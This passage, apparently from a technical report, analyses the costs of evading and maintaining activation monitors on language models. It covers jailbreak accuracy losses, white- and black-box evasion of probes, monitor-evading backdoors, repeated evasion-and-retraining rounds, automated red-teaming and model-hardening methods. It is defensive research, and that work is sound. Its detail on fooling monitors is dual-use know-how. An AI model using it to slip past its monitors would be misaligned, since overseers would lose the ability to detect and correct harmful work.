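Normal accuracy is the same model's accuracy before anyone trains or instructs it to refuse the questions. Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answers, so refusals do not affect it. The quality term in the cost formula is therefore 1 − tax.

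The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the jailbreak. Jailbreaks that succeeded equally often could have very different taxes, so an attacker cannot judge the quality of the answers from the success rate. Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the tax was no lower for the larger models.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a different pattern in newer models when they tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. The researchers advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe to release.

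Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%. Nikolić and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear increase in the loss as mathematics problems became harder.

These figures may not carry over to activation monitors. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 relied on encoded text, and Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often failed because they could not decode it. Stronger models therefore do better partly because they are better at decoding, which evading an activation monitor may not require.

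One automated attack could lower the score of Anthropic's exchange classifier without making the model's answers any worse. That classifier is separate from the model it protects, so an input can mislead it while leaving the model's work on the question largely undisturbed. An activation monitor computes its score from the model's activations during that work, so we have more reason to expect that evading it will make the answers worse. A capable model may still have enough alternative ways of doing a task to keep the loss small.

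### How access changes the cost

The strongest evasion results, including the SQL experiment, assume white-box access. Bailey and colleagues also tested attackers who could see the model's output probabilities and the monitor's score but not the model's internals. These attackers only partly evaded the monitors and obtained harmful answers less often. Monitors that covered the model's answer were harder to evade than those that covered only the request. The test used just 20 requests, so the exact rates are uncertain.

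With this weaker access, the researchers tried and failed to find an evasion that worked for many requests, so they had to run a separate, long search for each one. The number of uses in the cost formula therefore falls to one. In the invented example from the first section, an evasion used 10,000 times costs $3.00 per useful success after a $2,000 search. If a weaker attacker needed only a $100 search but had to repeat it for every request, the cost per useful success would be ($100 + $1) / (0.5 × 0.8), or $252.50.

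Customers of a commercial service usually see even less. They may learn only whether the system blocked a request, which is far less informative than a score. Bailey and colleagues did not test this case. Such limits may not be enough, because the automated attack in the study by Zhu and colleagues needed only black-box access. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful test prompts past Anthropic's exchange classifier, depending on the Claude model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. It is still unknown how much a comparable attack on an activation monitor would reduce task performance.

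Keeping the monitor secret gives limited protection. Evasions aimed at one monitor often worked against others, so an attacker may not need to know which one a company uses. But evasions aimed at probes did not fool out-of-distribution detectors, which flag activations that look unusual.

Attackers with access to the model's training can instead plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. When Bailey and colleagues gave the attacker full control of the training, a backdoor that evaded several kinds of monitor worked 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.5% for one not designed to evade them. The researchers had required the evasive version to perform about as well as the other, so these figures show that such an attack is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

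An attacker who could only tamper with some of the training data faced a harder tradeoff between reliability and avoiding detection. In three examples from the paper, an easily detected backdoor worked 99% of the time, while two that were harder to detect worked 65% and 60% of the time. At 60%, the attacker needs on average 65% more attempts per success than at 99%. The attacker also has to guess details of the company's training process in advance, and a wrong guess could waste the effort.

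### What a halved success rate adds to the attacker's bill

Suppose that evasion halves the share of correct SQL queries, from 34.8% to 17.4%. The size of this loss is an assumption, as are the prices. The search costs $2,000, each attempt costs $1, and every attempt gets past the monitor. The cost of a working query is then

($2,000 / number of attempts + $1 + cost of checking) / share of queries that work

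| Attempts | Cost of checking each answer | 34.8% correct | 17.4% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0 | $60.34 | $120.69 |
| 10,000 | $0 | $3.45 | $6.90 |
| 10,000 | $20 | $60.92 | $121.84 |

As in the earlier example, the cost doubles in every row. At 10,000 attempts with free checking, the tax adds $3.45 to each working query, which few attackers would notice. If a person has to spend $20 worth of time checking each answer, the tax rises to about $61. The tax therefore protects best where mistakes are expensive to find. It protects less well against attackers who want code, because they can often run it and discard what fails.

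The calculation assumes that the attacker can make up for a failure by trying again, but retrying doesn't help if evasion leaves the model unable to solve certain problems at all.

A small loss in performance can also compound over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time. If evasion lowers the success rate for each step to 90%, that falls to 12%, and the attacker needs roughly three times as many attempts per success. Zhu and colleagues suggest that compounding errors may explain why performance fell more on reasoning tasks, but they did not test this.

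An attacker will also compare the weakened model with the alternatives. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort still scored higher on all five sets of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Even if evasion noticeably lowers a model's performance, an attacker has no reason to switch if the best unmonitored model is weaker still.

### What a convincing test would need

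Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, so that they could measure accuracy exactly and compare it with the unrestricted model's. In one experiment they reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous. To check whether the new wording alone made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about harmless but equally odd subjects, such as unicorns.

A test of activation monitors needs similar controls. One would disturb the model in the same way and to the same degree without hiding anything, and another would hide a concept that the task does not depend on. If accuracy fell just as far in either case, little of the loss could be attributed to the monitor. The SQL experiment compares evasion with an undisturbed model, but the loss grew as layers were added, which makes it less likely that the disturbance alone was responsible.

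The tasks should be hard enough that the model often fails even when it isn't evading a monitor, and some should take many steps. There should also be many of them, because at an accuracy of about 35%, measuring a difference between two conditions to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 1,900 questions per condition, about nine times as many as in the SQL experiment. Testing the same questions in both conditions would reduce that number.

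The test needs larger models, because a model that solves only a third of the problems may have little capacity to spare for doing the work in another way. It should also give the attacker steadily larger search budgets. If the performance loss disappears after ten or a hundred times as much searching, it came from a poor search. If the loss levels off above zero, hiding the behaviour probably conflicts with doing the task well.

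Evaluations should report, at each budget, the share of attempts that both escape the monitor and produce a correct answer. If 90% of attempts escape and 20% of those are correct, the attacker succeeds 18% of the time. If only 50% escape but 34% of those are correct, the attacker succeeds 17% of the time. The two evasions are almost equally useful to an attacker who can keep trying, but the first looks far more dangerous if the test measures only the monitor's recall.

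## Adding more monitors and retraining them

A defender can run several monitors as an ensemble, or retrain a monitor on attacks it has missed, without changing the model. Both take little computing power, but it is less clear how much protection the extra monitors add, and keeping them accurate takes a lot of human work.

### The price of an ensemble

In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, linear probes on all 32 layers added about 0.002% to the model's computation. Giving every probe 512 hidden units raises this to about 0.8%.

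Out-of-distribution detectors can cost more. A common design learns the average μ of the activations on ordinary text and a matrix Σ that records how they vary together. It then measures how far new activations x lie from that average:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With 4,096 activations, Σ⁻¹ has 16.8 million entries, so each layer needs about 33.6 million operations. Even this design takes little compute if the monitor reads only the last token of the request, as some do. The last column of the table assumes the model processes 1,000 tokens for each one the monitor reads.

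| Monitors on all 32 layers | Operations per token read | Added compute, every token | Added compute, one token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe per layer | 262,144 | 0.0016% | 0.0000016% |
| 70 linear probes per layer | 18.4 million | 0.11% | 0.00011% |
| One 512-unit probe per layer | 134 million | 0.84% | 0.00084% |
| One out-of-distribution detector per layer | 1.07 billion | 6.7% | 0.0067% |

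False alarms limit the size of an ensemble sooner than compute does. If 32 monitors each flag 1% of harmless requests independently, and a single alarm is enough to flag a request, the system flags 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%, of harmless requests. To bring the total back to 1%, the operator has to raise each monitor's threshold until it flags only about 0.03%, which lets more attacks through. Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but 31 low scores can then outweigh one high score.

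### Why monitors miss the same attacks

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second monitor adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the share that each monitor misses and r the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

At r = 0.5, 12% of attacks get past both monitors, three times as many as with independent misses.

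Monitors that read the same activations tend to be fooled by the same evasions. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues found that evasions aimed at a linear probe also fooled probes with a hidden layer. Evasions aimed at monitors of the model's answer also fooled monitors of the request, but the reverse did not hold. Evasions aimed at an out-of-distribution detector fooled probes that read the request, but evasions aimed at probes did not fool such detectors.

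The researchers tentatively suggest that activations must resemble those from ordinary text to get past an out-of-distribution detector, and that a probe will usually score such activations as harmless. Activations that get past a probe can still look unusual to the detector. This would explain why a defender who has only probes gains much more from adding a detector than a defender who already has a detector gains from adding a probe on the request. However, the backdoor described earlier evaded both kinds of monitor at once.

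Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that monitors that pool evidence over a whole answer were harder to evade than monitors that score each token separately.

A monitor that reads text can catch attacks that a probe misses. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the scores from their probe and a small language model trained for the same job. The combination missed fewer recorded attacks than either monitor alone. Pairing the small language model with an even smaller one helped much less. The probe and the small language model ranked conversations less similarly than the two language models did, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. A weighted average requires the language model to read every conversation, so the operator loses the savings from staging.

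Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, warned in a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that probes can make a company's defences "more correlated" because they all rely on the main model's activations. He added that a probe can use everything the main model understands, while a small separate filter may fail to understand text that the main model can read. For a single layer of defence, he would choose a monitor that reads the transcript, including the model's written reasoning.

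His warning is compatible with the results of Cunningham and colleagues, because adding a first probe to a defence made of text classifiers increases its variety, but adding a tenth does little more. The model's own refusals also depend on its activations, so one attack could weaken both the refusals and the probes. Bailey and colleagues saw signs of this in two models that other researchers had trained, through their activations, to resist attacks. Attacks aimed only at that resistance also fooled many of the separate monitors. The overlap that Cunningham and colleagues measured may understate the problem, because the recorded attackers were not trying to evade the probe.

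### One round of retraining

Retraining starts with attacks that the monitor missed, and these are expensive to find in live traffic. Suppose that one request in a million is an attack, that the monitor misses one attack in ten, and that a language model rechecks the requests the monitor clears for a tenth of a cent each. Even if the language model makes no mistakes, finding one missed attack means rechecking about ten million requests, which costs $10,000. An operator will usually do better to pay testers or to have a language model generate test cases.

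The operator then labels the new cases, adds them to the old training data and fits the probe again. The new probe's scores follow a different scale, so the old threshold no longer gives the same false positive rate. Setting a new threshold requires harmless examples, and a stricter limit on the false positive rate requires more of them. Gao's formula gives 299 examples for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

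Before deploying the new probe, the operator has to test it on old attacks and on harmless requests. A probe that has learned to flag a new kind of attack may also flag harmless requests that resemble it. The harmless requests in the test must not have been used to choose the probe or its threshold. If the operator tries ten retrained versions on the same requests and keeps the best one, that version's score on those requests will probably overstate how well it works.

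Faster rounds shorten the time an evasion stays useful. Suppose the attacker in the first section's invented example, who spends $2,000 on a search, uses the evasion 100 times a day. The attacker pays $4.17 per useful success if the operator takes 30 days to notice the evasion and close the gap, and $52.50 if the operator takes one day. Retraining can therefore be worthwhile even if the attacker can always find another evasion.

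### Seventy rounds of evasion and retraining

Bailey and colleagues tested whether repeatedly retraining a monitor would eventually stop attackers from evading it. They used Meta's openly released Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with monitors that read only the end of the request. In each round, the attacker searched for an evasion that worked for many requests, and the defender retrained the monitor on that evasion and all earlier ones.

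The researchers tried two kinds of monitor. The first was a probe with a hidden layer of 64 units. The second was an ensemble that gained one linear probe in every round. To make each new probe, the defender took the average activations for the latest evasion and subtracted the average for harmless requests, which gave a direction d. After k rounds, the ensemble's score for activations x was the highest similarity to any direction collected so far:

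score = max( cos(x, d₁), cos(x, d₂), …, cos(x, d_k) )

Such an ensemble can grow for many rounds before the computation it needs becomes significant. After 70 rounds, it needs about 18 million operations for the single token it reads, roughly a thousandth of what the model uses to process that token. But a new direction can raise a harmless request's score but never lower it, so the defender may have to raise the threshold as the ensemble grows to keep the false positive rate fixed.

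Both monitors learned to catch every past evasion, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker was still finding new ones, the last of which scored as low as harmless requests. Against the hidden-layer probe, the attacks kept producing harmful answers at a high rate. Against the ensemble, the success rate was noisier and averaged about 50%. The researchers suspect that this reflects chance failures of the attacker's search, and that the ensemble is not fundamentally stronger. If so, the attacker can rerun a failed search. If half of all searches failed outright, the attacker would need two on average for each success.

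The experiment leaves open whether retraining eventually converges. If each of the 70 rounds closed at least one gap, the result shows only that the monitor started with more than 70 gaps. A layer with 4,096 activations has room for 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and 70 is less than 2% of that. Nobody knows how many of these directions a harmful request can use. Bailey and colleagues say a much longer run might exhaust the attacker's options, although they saw no clear sign that the defender was making progress.

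Each round in this experiment supplied only one new evasion, but an operator could collect many different ones before retraining. The operator could also add monitors that are harder to evade because they cover the model's answers. The experiment's attacker had white-box access and more control over the input than a customer of a commercial service has.

### Finding failures with a language model

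If new evasions keep appearing, developers have to keep looking for them. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) automated part of this search. They tested a probe for high-stakes conversations, built on Llama 3.3 70B by the method of McKenzie and colleagues. A language model wrote five conversations, the probe classified them, and GPT-5 judged whether each was really high-stakes. The first model then received the results and wrote five more, for 20 rounds. The procedure required no training and no access to the probe's internals.

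The table shows how often the probe was wrong about these conversations in the first batch and in the second half of the run, for each of four models that wrote them.

| Model writing the conversations | High-stakes missed, first batch | High-stakes missed, second half | Low-stakes flagged, first batch | Low-stakes flagged, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
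| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

These rates are poor estimates of how often the probe would fail on real traffic, because the models were trying to make it fail. But the search can be productive. Over a full run of 100 conversations, GPT-5 produced about 49 high-stakes ones that the probe missed. At a hypothetical two cents to write, classify and judge each conversation, each missed case would cost about four cents to find.

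At the end of a run, the model that wrote the conversations also summarised which kinds had fooled the probe. Blandfort and Graham, who paid for the project themselves, ran a second set of tests on the smaller Qwen3-8B, mainly to save money. False alarms in these tests included a question about a $0.99 purchase whose licence contained a lot of legal language, and a group of conversations in which emergency-room patients asked a chatbot about practical matters such as wi-fi. A defender can add similar harmless examples to the training data.

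The judge can mislabel conversations. It rated a user's trouble updating the mailing address on an investment account as high-stakes, and the researchers disagreed. Even a small error rate can matter, because the search looks for cases where the probe and the judge differ. Suppose each is wrong about 5% of conversations, independently of the other. They would then disagree about 9.5% of conversations, and the judge would be wrong in half of these, so half of the probe's apparent failures would be mislabeled. The share is smaller when the search finds many real failures, but a person should still check the cases before they are added to the training data.

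A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence that a probe is sound. In one run, 78% of the conversations that Gemma-3-27B wrote to evade the probe succeeded, but in two other runs it found no misses. The models tended to settle on a strategy within the first three rounds, so Blandfort and Graham recommend several separate runs over one long one. Getting an overall picture of the probe's weaknesses still took some manual work. The researchers did not test whether retraining on the failures improves the probe, leaving that for later work.

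### Changes to the server and the model

Monitors can also become unreliable without any attacker. The mildest cause is a change in how the server runs the model. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers, which affects how it rounds them. Operators may also use less precise numbers to save memory. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It trained each probe under one combination of batch size and precision and tested it under others.

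For probes that read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between runs. For probes that read the 20th token of the answer, 2.8% changed, nearly always because the text was different. A rounding difference can lead the model to choose another word, after which the rest of the answer diverges. When two runs had produced the same tokens, 0.15% of verdicts at the 20th token changed, compared with 12.9% when the tokens differed.

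These results suggest that operators do not need to retrain a probe whenever they change the batch size or precision. But they should compare its individual verdicts before and after the change, because many of the differences don't show up in average accuracy. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average because the changes in each direction almost cancelled out. If 2.8% of verdicts changed, about 280,000 of every ten million requests would get a different decision.

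Khatri used fairly easy tasks, judging the tone of film reviews and spotting spam. Safety probes handle harder cases at low false positive rates, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive. The batches, of at most 16, were also small for a commercial service. An operator who needs reproducible verdicts on answers can run the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe. This takes another 16 billion operations per token for the 8-billion-parameter example, so it makes more sense for disputed cases than for all traffic.

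Changes to the model's weights cause more trouble. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that most probes kept working after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, but that fine-tuning (further training on new data) often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether the model refuses or complies were fairly stable. Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning, starting with those most likely to have failed, and using a realignment method that needs no new labels as the default repair.

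A retest has to cover a probe's threshold as well as its accuracy. Das and Fioretto moved probes from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to the instruction-tuned version. Accuracy fell at most layers, and they advised retraining probes after fine-tuning. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which discusses their work, repeated that step with a fixed threshold, and the false positive rate stayed within a factor of two. That margin is still wide for an operator, because false alarms could almost double.

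### What one round costs

The table shows the cost of one round of retraining for a linear probe on all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. All the figures are invented. Reviewers earn $30 an hour and spend two minutes on each example. A chip costs $3 an hour and performs 200 trillion useful operations per second. The training set holds 20,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and the probe's input is each example's average activations.

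| Step | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate test conversations | 2,000 at two cents | $40 |
| Check the apparent failures | 1,000 at $1 | $1,000 |
| Compute the activations | 20 million tokens | $1.33 |
| Fit the probe | Less than a second | Under $0.01 |
| Check harmless examples for the threshold and the final test | 6,000 at $1 | $6,000 |

The round costs about $7,040, and more than 99% of that goes to paying people to check examples. Using a larger probe, or training it a hundred times from different starting points, would barely change the total.

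The labels apply to the text, so the operator can reuse many of them when the model changes. In this example, recomputing the activations for a monitor that reads only requests costs $1.33, although the operator still has to check the new version for failures. A monitor that reads answers costs more to update, because the new model writes different answers and someone has to label them.

Monitors for the same behaviour can also share labels, so ten probes for one behaviour cost little more to maintain than one. Ten probes for ten different behaviours cost about $70,000 per round of retraining, or roughly $845,000 a year if the operator retrains them every month. Expert testing is an additional expense. Repeating the 1,736 hours of red-teaming on Anthropic's system would cost $173,600 at $100 an hour, which is another invented price.

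## Training the model so that its monitors are harder to evade

Retraining a monitor leaves the model unchanged, including all the ways it can do harmful work without setting off the monitor. A defender who controls the model's weights can instead train the model so that harmful requests keep producing activations the monitor can detect, even when an attacker tries to disguise them. This can make evasion much harder, but it also changes the model that every customer uses.

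### How obfuscated adversarial training works

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, the study that included the 70 rounds of monitor retraining, Bailey and colleagues also made an early attempt at training the model. They call the method obfuscated adversarial training, or OAT. It has five steps:

1. Train a probe to tell harmful text from harmless text by the model's activations.
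2. Freeze the probe, so that it stays the same for the rest of the training.
3. Take a batch of harmful requests and search for altered versions that the model answers but the probe scores as harmless.
4. Update the model so that the probe gives the right scores again, both for the altered requests and for harmless text.
5. Go back to step 3 with a new batch.

The update in step 4 reduces the sum of two terms:

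loss = error of the probe + λ × change in the model's predictions

Because the probe is frozen, the first term can fall only if the model's activations change. The second term penalises the model for predicting different words from the original model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, training might reduce the first term but make the model's answers worse.

In the earlier sketch, an attacker could lower a probe's score along one direction, w, while the model used another direction, u, to produce its answer. Retraining the probe gives it a new w, but the attacker can look for another direction that the probe doesn't cover. OAT keeps w fixed and trains the model to produce a signal along w whenever it handles a harmful request. The attacker then has to suppress that signal. If the model doesn't need the signal to write its answer, a long enough search may still find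 a way to suppress it.

OAT needs no new labels, because a disguised harmful request is still harmful. This saves money compared with retraining a monitor, where most of the money is spent on checking examples. People still have to test the finished model.

Bailey and colleagues tried OAT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the probe for 1,024 steps and then updated the model 2,048 times. Each update used 16 examples and followed 32 search steps. The updates changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Every 128 updates, they tested the probe on a newly found evasion, and the probe's recall rose during training.

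### What OAT did to the attacker's costs

A model trained against short searches may still be vulnerable to long ones, so the final test gave the attacker far more than 32 steps. Before OAT, the attacker needed 256 optimisation steps, or about 10 minutes on one GPU, to reduce the probe's recall to zero at a 1% false positive rate, and the attack drew harmful answers to 95% of requests. After OAT, the same result took 16,384 steps, or about 10 hours, and the attack drew harmful answers to 35% of requests.

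The number of steps rose 64-fold. At the invented chip price used earlier, $3 an hour, the cost of the search rose from $0.50 to $30. Almost anyone able to carry out such an attack could still afford that. A customer of a commercial service, with less access than the attacker in this test, would probably have to spend more.

The lower success rate adds to the attacker's costs. Both searches were for a single evasion that would work on many requests, so the cost per success depends on how often the attacker uses it. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that each use costs one cent and that successful answers are equally good before and after OAT.

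| Number of uses | Cost per success before OAT | Cost per success after OAT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.54 | $85.74 | 160-fold |
| 100 | $0.016 | $0.89 | 56-fold |
| 10,000 | $0.011 | $0.037 | 3.5-fold |

At 10,000 uses, the search costs only a fraction of a cent per use, so most of the remaining increase comes from the lower success rate.

As before, these figures assume that retrying helps. If the evasion always works on some requests and never on others, an attacker with one particular question has roughly a two-in-three chance of getting nothing from the search.

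The 64-fold figure is rough. It compares one budget for each model, so the attacker may have reached zero recall in fewer than 16,384 steps. But an attacker who wanted to get back to 95% success would need more steps than that, and might never get there. Bailey and colleagues expect that a longer search, or one that gave more weight to getting harmful answers, would succeed more than 35% of the time. They conclude that OAT greatly increases the computation needed to find a successful attack but does not produce a robust monitor.

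### What OAT costs the defender

The February 2025 version of the paper lists the training settings but not the GPU hours OAT took or the hardened model's scores on general benchmarks.

The training settings give a rough estimate of OAT's compute. The run took 32 search steps before each of its 2,048 updates, which makes 67,584 steps including the updates. The attacker's 10-hour search took about 2.2 seconds per step. At that speed, OAT would take about 41 hours and cost $124. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because the two searches may have processed different numbers of examples at once. On this estimate, the defender spends about four times as much as one attacker, but only once for each version of the model.

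The missing benchmark scores matter more, because they would help to show how much OAT reduces the model's capabilities. The penalty on changed predictions should limit that loss, but without test results an operator can't tell how well the penalty works.

OAT may also disrupt other monitors, because it is a form of fine-tuning, and Duan found that fine-tuning often made probes unreliable. An operator with ten monitors on one model would have to retest all of them after hardening the model for one. Bailey and colleagues tested only a linear probe for harmfulness, so it is unclear whether a single run could harden the model for several monitors.

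### A case study of two smaller models

A small case study from 2026 examined OAT-style versions of two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model had six frozen linear probes on different layers. The researcher used 500 harmless examples to set each model's threshold at a 1% false positive rate.

The researcher ran three searches for each of 20 harmful requests at every budget, which gave 60 answers per budget. Another language model graded the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. For comparison, the researcher ran equally long searches without trying to evade the probes, and the probes caught every resulting answer. The last column of the table shows how much less harmful the answers were when the attacker tried to evade the probes.

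| Model | Search steps | Answers caught | Harm score when hiding | Harm score without hiding | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32 | 21.7% | 0.684 | 0.823 | 0.14 |
| 1 billion | 64 | 1.7% | 0.734 | 0.833 | 0.10 |
| 1 billion | 128 | 0% | 0.770 | 0.844 | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 256 | 0% | 0.806 | 0.853 | 0.05 |
| 3 billion | 32 | 61.7% | 0.766 | 0.798 | 0.03 |
| 3 billion | 64 | 35.0% | 0.763 | 0.839 | 0.08 |
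| 3 billion | 128 | 13.3% | 0.755 | 0.853 | 0.10 |
| 3 billion | 256 | 0% | 0.810 | 0.852 | 0.04 |

The researcher's conclusion that the loss from hiding shrinks as the search budget grows holds for the smaller model, but in the larger one the loss roughly tripled between 32 and 128 steps before it fell. By 256 steps, it was small in both models. The larger model's loss was probably low at 32 steps because such a short search hid very little. The probes still caught most of the model's answers at that point.

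Scoring every caught answer as zero better measures what the attacker gained. By that measure, the average harm score rose from 0.50 at 32 steps to 0.81 at 256 in the smaller model, and from 0.22 to 0.81 in the larger one. It rose with every increase in budget, even as the larger model's loss from hiding grew.

The answers were at most 200 tokens long, and nobody checked whether they were correct, so these scores could miss the kind of loss that appeared in the SQL experiment.

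The study also found that each adapter contained a component that pushed activations along the direction the probes read. At 32 steps, removing this component lowered detection by 10.6 percentage points more than removing a random one of the same size in the smaller model, and by 7.8 points more in the larger. This supports the idea that the training adds a signal the probes can detect. Longer searches overcame this signal in the larger model by cutting the component's contribution by about 65%. In the smaller model, the contribution grew, but other changes in the activations outweighed it.

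The study had only one trained model of each size, so another training run might give quite different results. It also had no models without this training for comparison, so it can't show whether the training made evasion harder at all. The 256 steps that defeated these models aren't directly comparable to the 16,384 in the original experiment, because each search here had to work on only one request, which is easier. The attacker would also have to run a new search for every request.

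The detection rates of zero are also uncertain. If we count the three answers to each request as one case, no detections in 20 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%.

### Latent adversarial training

OAT grew out of an older method that trains the model to refuse and involves no monitor. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, altered a model's activations directly during training. For each harmful request, the program alternates between two calculations:

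search: find a change δ to the activations, within a size limit, that makes a harmful answer likely

update: change the weights so that a refusal is likely even with δ in place

The researchers usually got better results by altering several layers at once, and settled on four layers spaced evenly through the model.

Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a combination of this method and a similar search at the model's input lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 100% to 99.8%. Ordinary refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, lowered neither score.

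The most effective of six kinds of attack succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 14.3% after refusal training, and 6.8% after the combined method. The researchers suspect that their grader counted many failed attacks as successes, so the real rates may be lower.

The combined method took nine times as much compute as refusal training. Each run still finished in under 12 hours on one GPU, which would cost less than $36 at $3 an hour. An earlier method called R2D2, which searches for attacks made of actual text, took 6,558 times as much compute as refusal training on Llama-2-7B-chat.

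Sheshadri and colleagues calculated these ratios by counting passes through the model. By that count, R2D2 needed more than 700 times as much compute as the combined method, but it used only about 36 times as many GPU hours. Counting passes doesn't account for a chip's ability to process many examples at once. The estimate of OAT's compute from its number of steps could be wrong for the same reason.

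### Activation consistency training

A newer method does not search for attacks during training. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, paired plain harmful requests with disguised versions of them. Models often refuse the plain request but answer the disguised one. The training makes the model process the disguised version the way it processed the plain one before this training.

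It does this at the last few tokens before the answer, typically about six. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn, so they are the same in both prompts. The loss is

sum over all layers and shared tokens of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. A similar term for harmless prompts discourages the model from changing how it handles them.

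The program computes h₀ once and stores it, so each training step takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model. OAT runs 32 search steps before every update. Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs of prompts for each model, plus 100 harmless prompts.

They compared the method with training on outputs, which teaches the model to reproduce the original model's whole response to the plain request. That response can run to thousands of tokens for models that reason at length before answering.

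To test the hardened models, the researchers trained a separate language model to attack each one and gave this attacker 40 tries at each request. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one try succeeded, along with MMLU scores.

| Model | Attack success: original | Activation training | Output training | MMLU: original | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
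| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 75.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% |

Activation training lowered MMLU scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points (range 2.7 to 7.9), compared with 1.7 for output training. On Qwen3-8B, activation training lowered the score by 4.3 points more than output training did, but it reduced the attacker's success rate from 30% to zero. On GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered the score by 5.5 points more, and the two methods gave equal protection in this test. An operator would have to try both methods on its own model to find out whether activation training gives more protection.

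The loss of accuracy also varied by task. Shah and colleagues trained other versions of the same models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model has to process. Activation training lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks without any attack by 0.8 points for Qwen3-8B and by 16.7 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Output training cut the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning from 69.6% to 6.7%. Other training settings avoided that collapse but gave less protection against adaptive attacks.

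These results measure protection against an attacker who can only send text and see the responses. Shah and colleagues warn that white-box attacks might still succeed. Bailey and colleagues used white-box attacks to test OAT, so the low success rates in the table don't show that activation consistency training is the stronger defence.

The researchers also got some of the protection without changing the weights. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the hardened and original models' activations to get a single direction. Adding these directions to the activations of the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks. At moderate strength, the model refused almost no harmless prompts, but at the highest strength tested, it refused about 21% of them. Adding the directions takes almost no compute, and an operator could do it only for selected requests, but finding them this way requires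 training a hardened model first.

### What a small loss of quality costs

On a busy service, even a small decline in answer quality can cost more than the compute for these training runs. Suppose a company handles ten million requests a day, hardening makes an extra 2.5% of answers wrong, and each wrong answer costs the company a tenth of a cent in lost business. The company then loses $250 a day, more than the estimated $124 cost of an OAT run. The 2.5% matches the fall in MMLU after latent adversarial training, but everyday requests differ from exam questions, so an operator would have to measure the loss on its own traffic.

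If the share of harmless requests the model answers fell by 0.2 percentage points, it would refuse 20,000 more of them a day, four times the total calculated earlier for Anthropic's monitoring system. But Sheshadri and colleagues tested harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, so the rate of wrongful refusals would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic.

An operator might reduce these losses by using the hardened model only where it seems necessary. OAT and activation consistency training both put their changes in an adapter, which a server can switch on for individual requests. If a first monitor sent the most suspicious 5% of requests to the hardened version, the $250 daily loss would fall to $12.50. But attacks that the first monitor missed would reach the original model. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

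### How hardening can weaken a monitor

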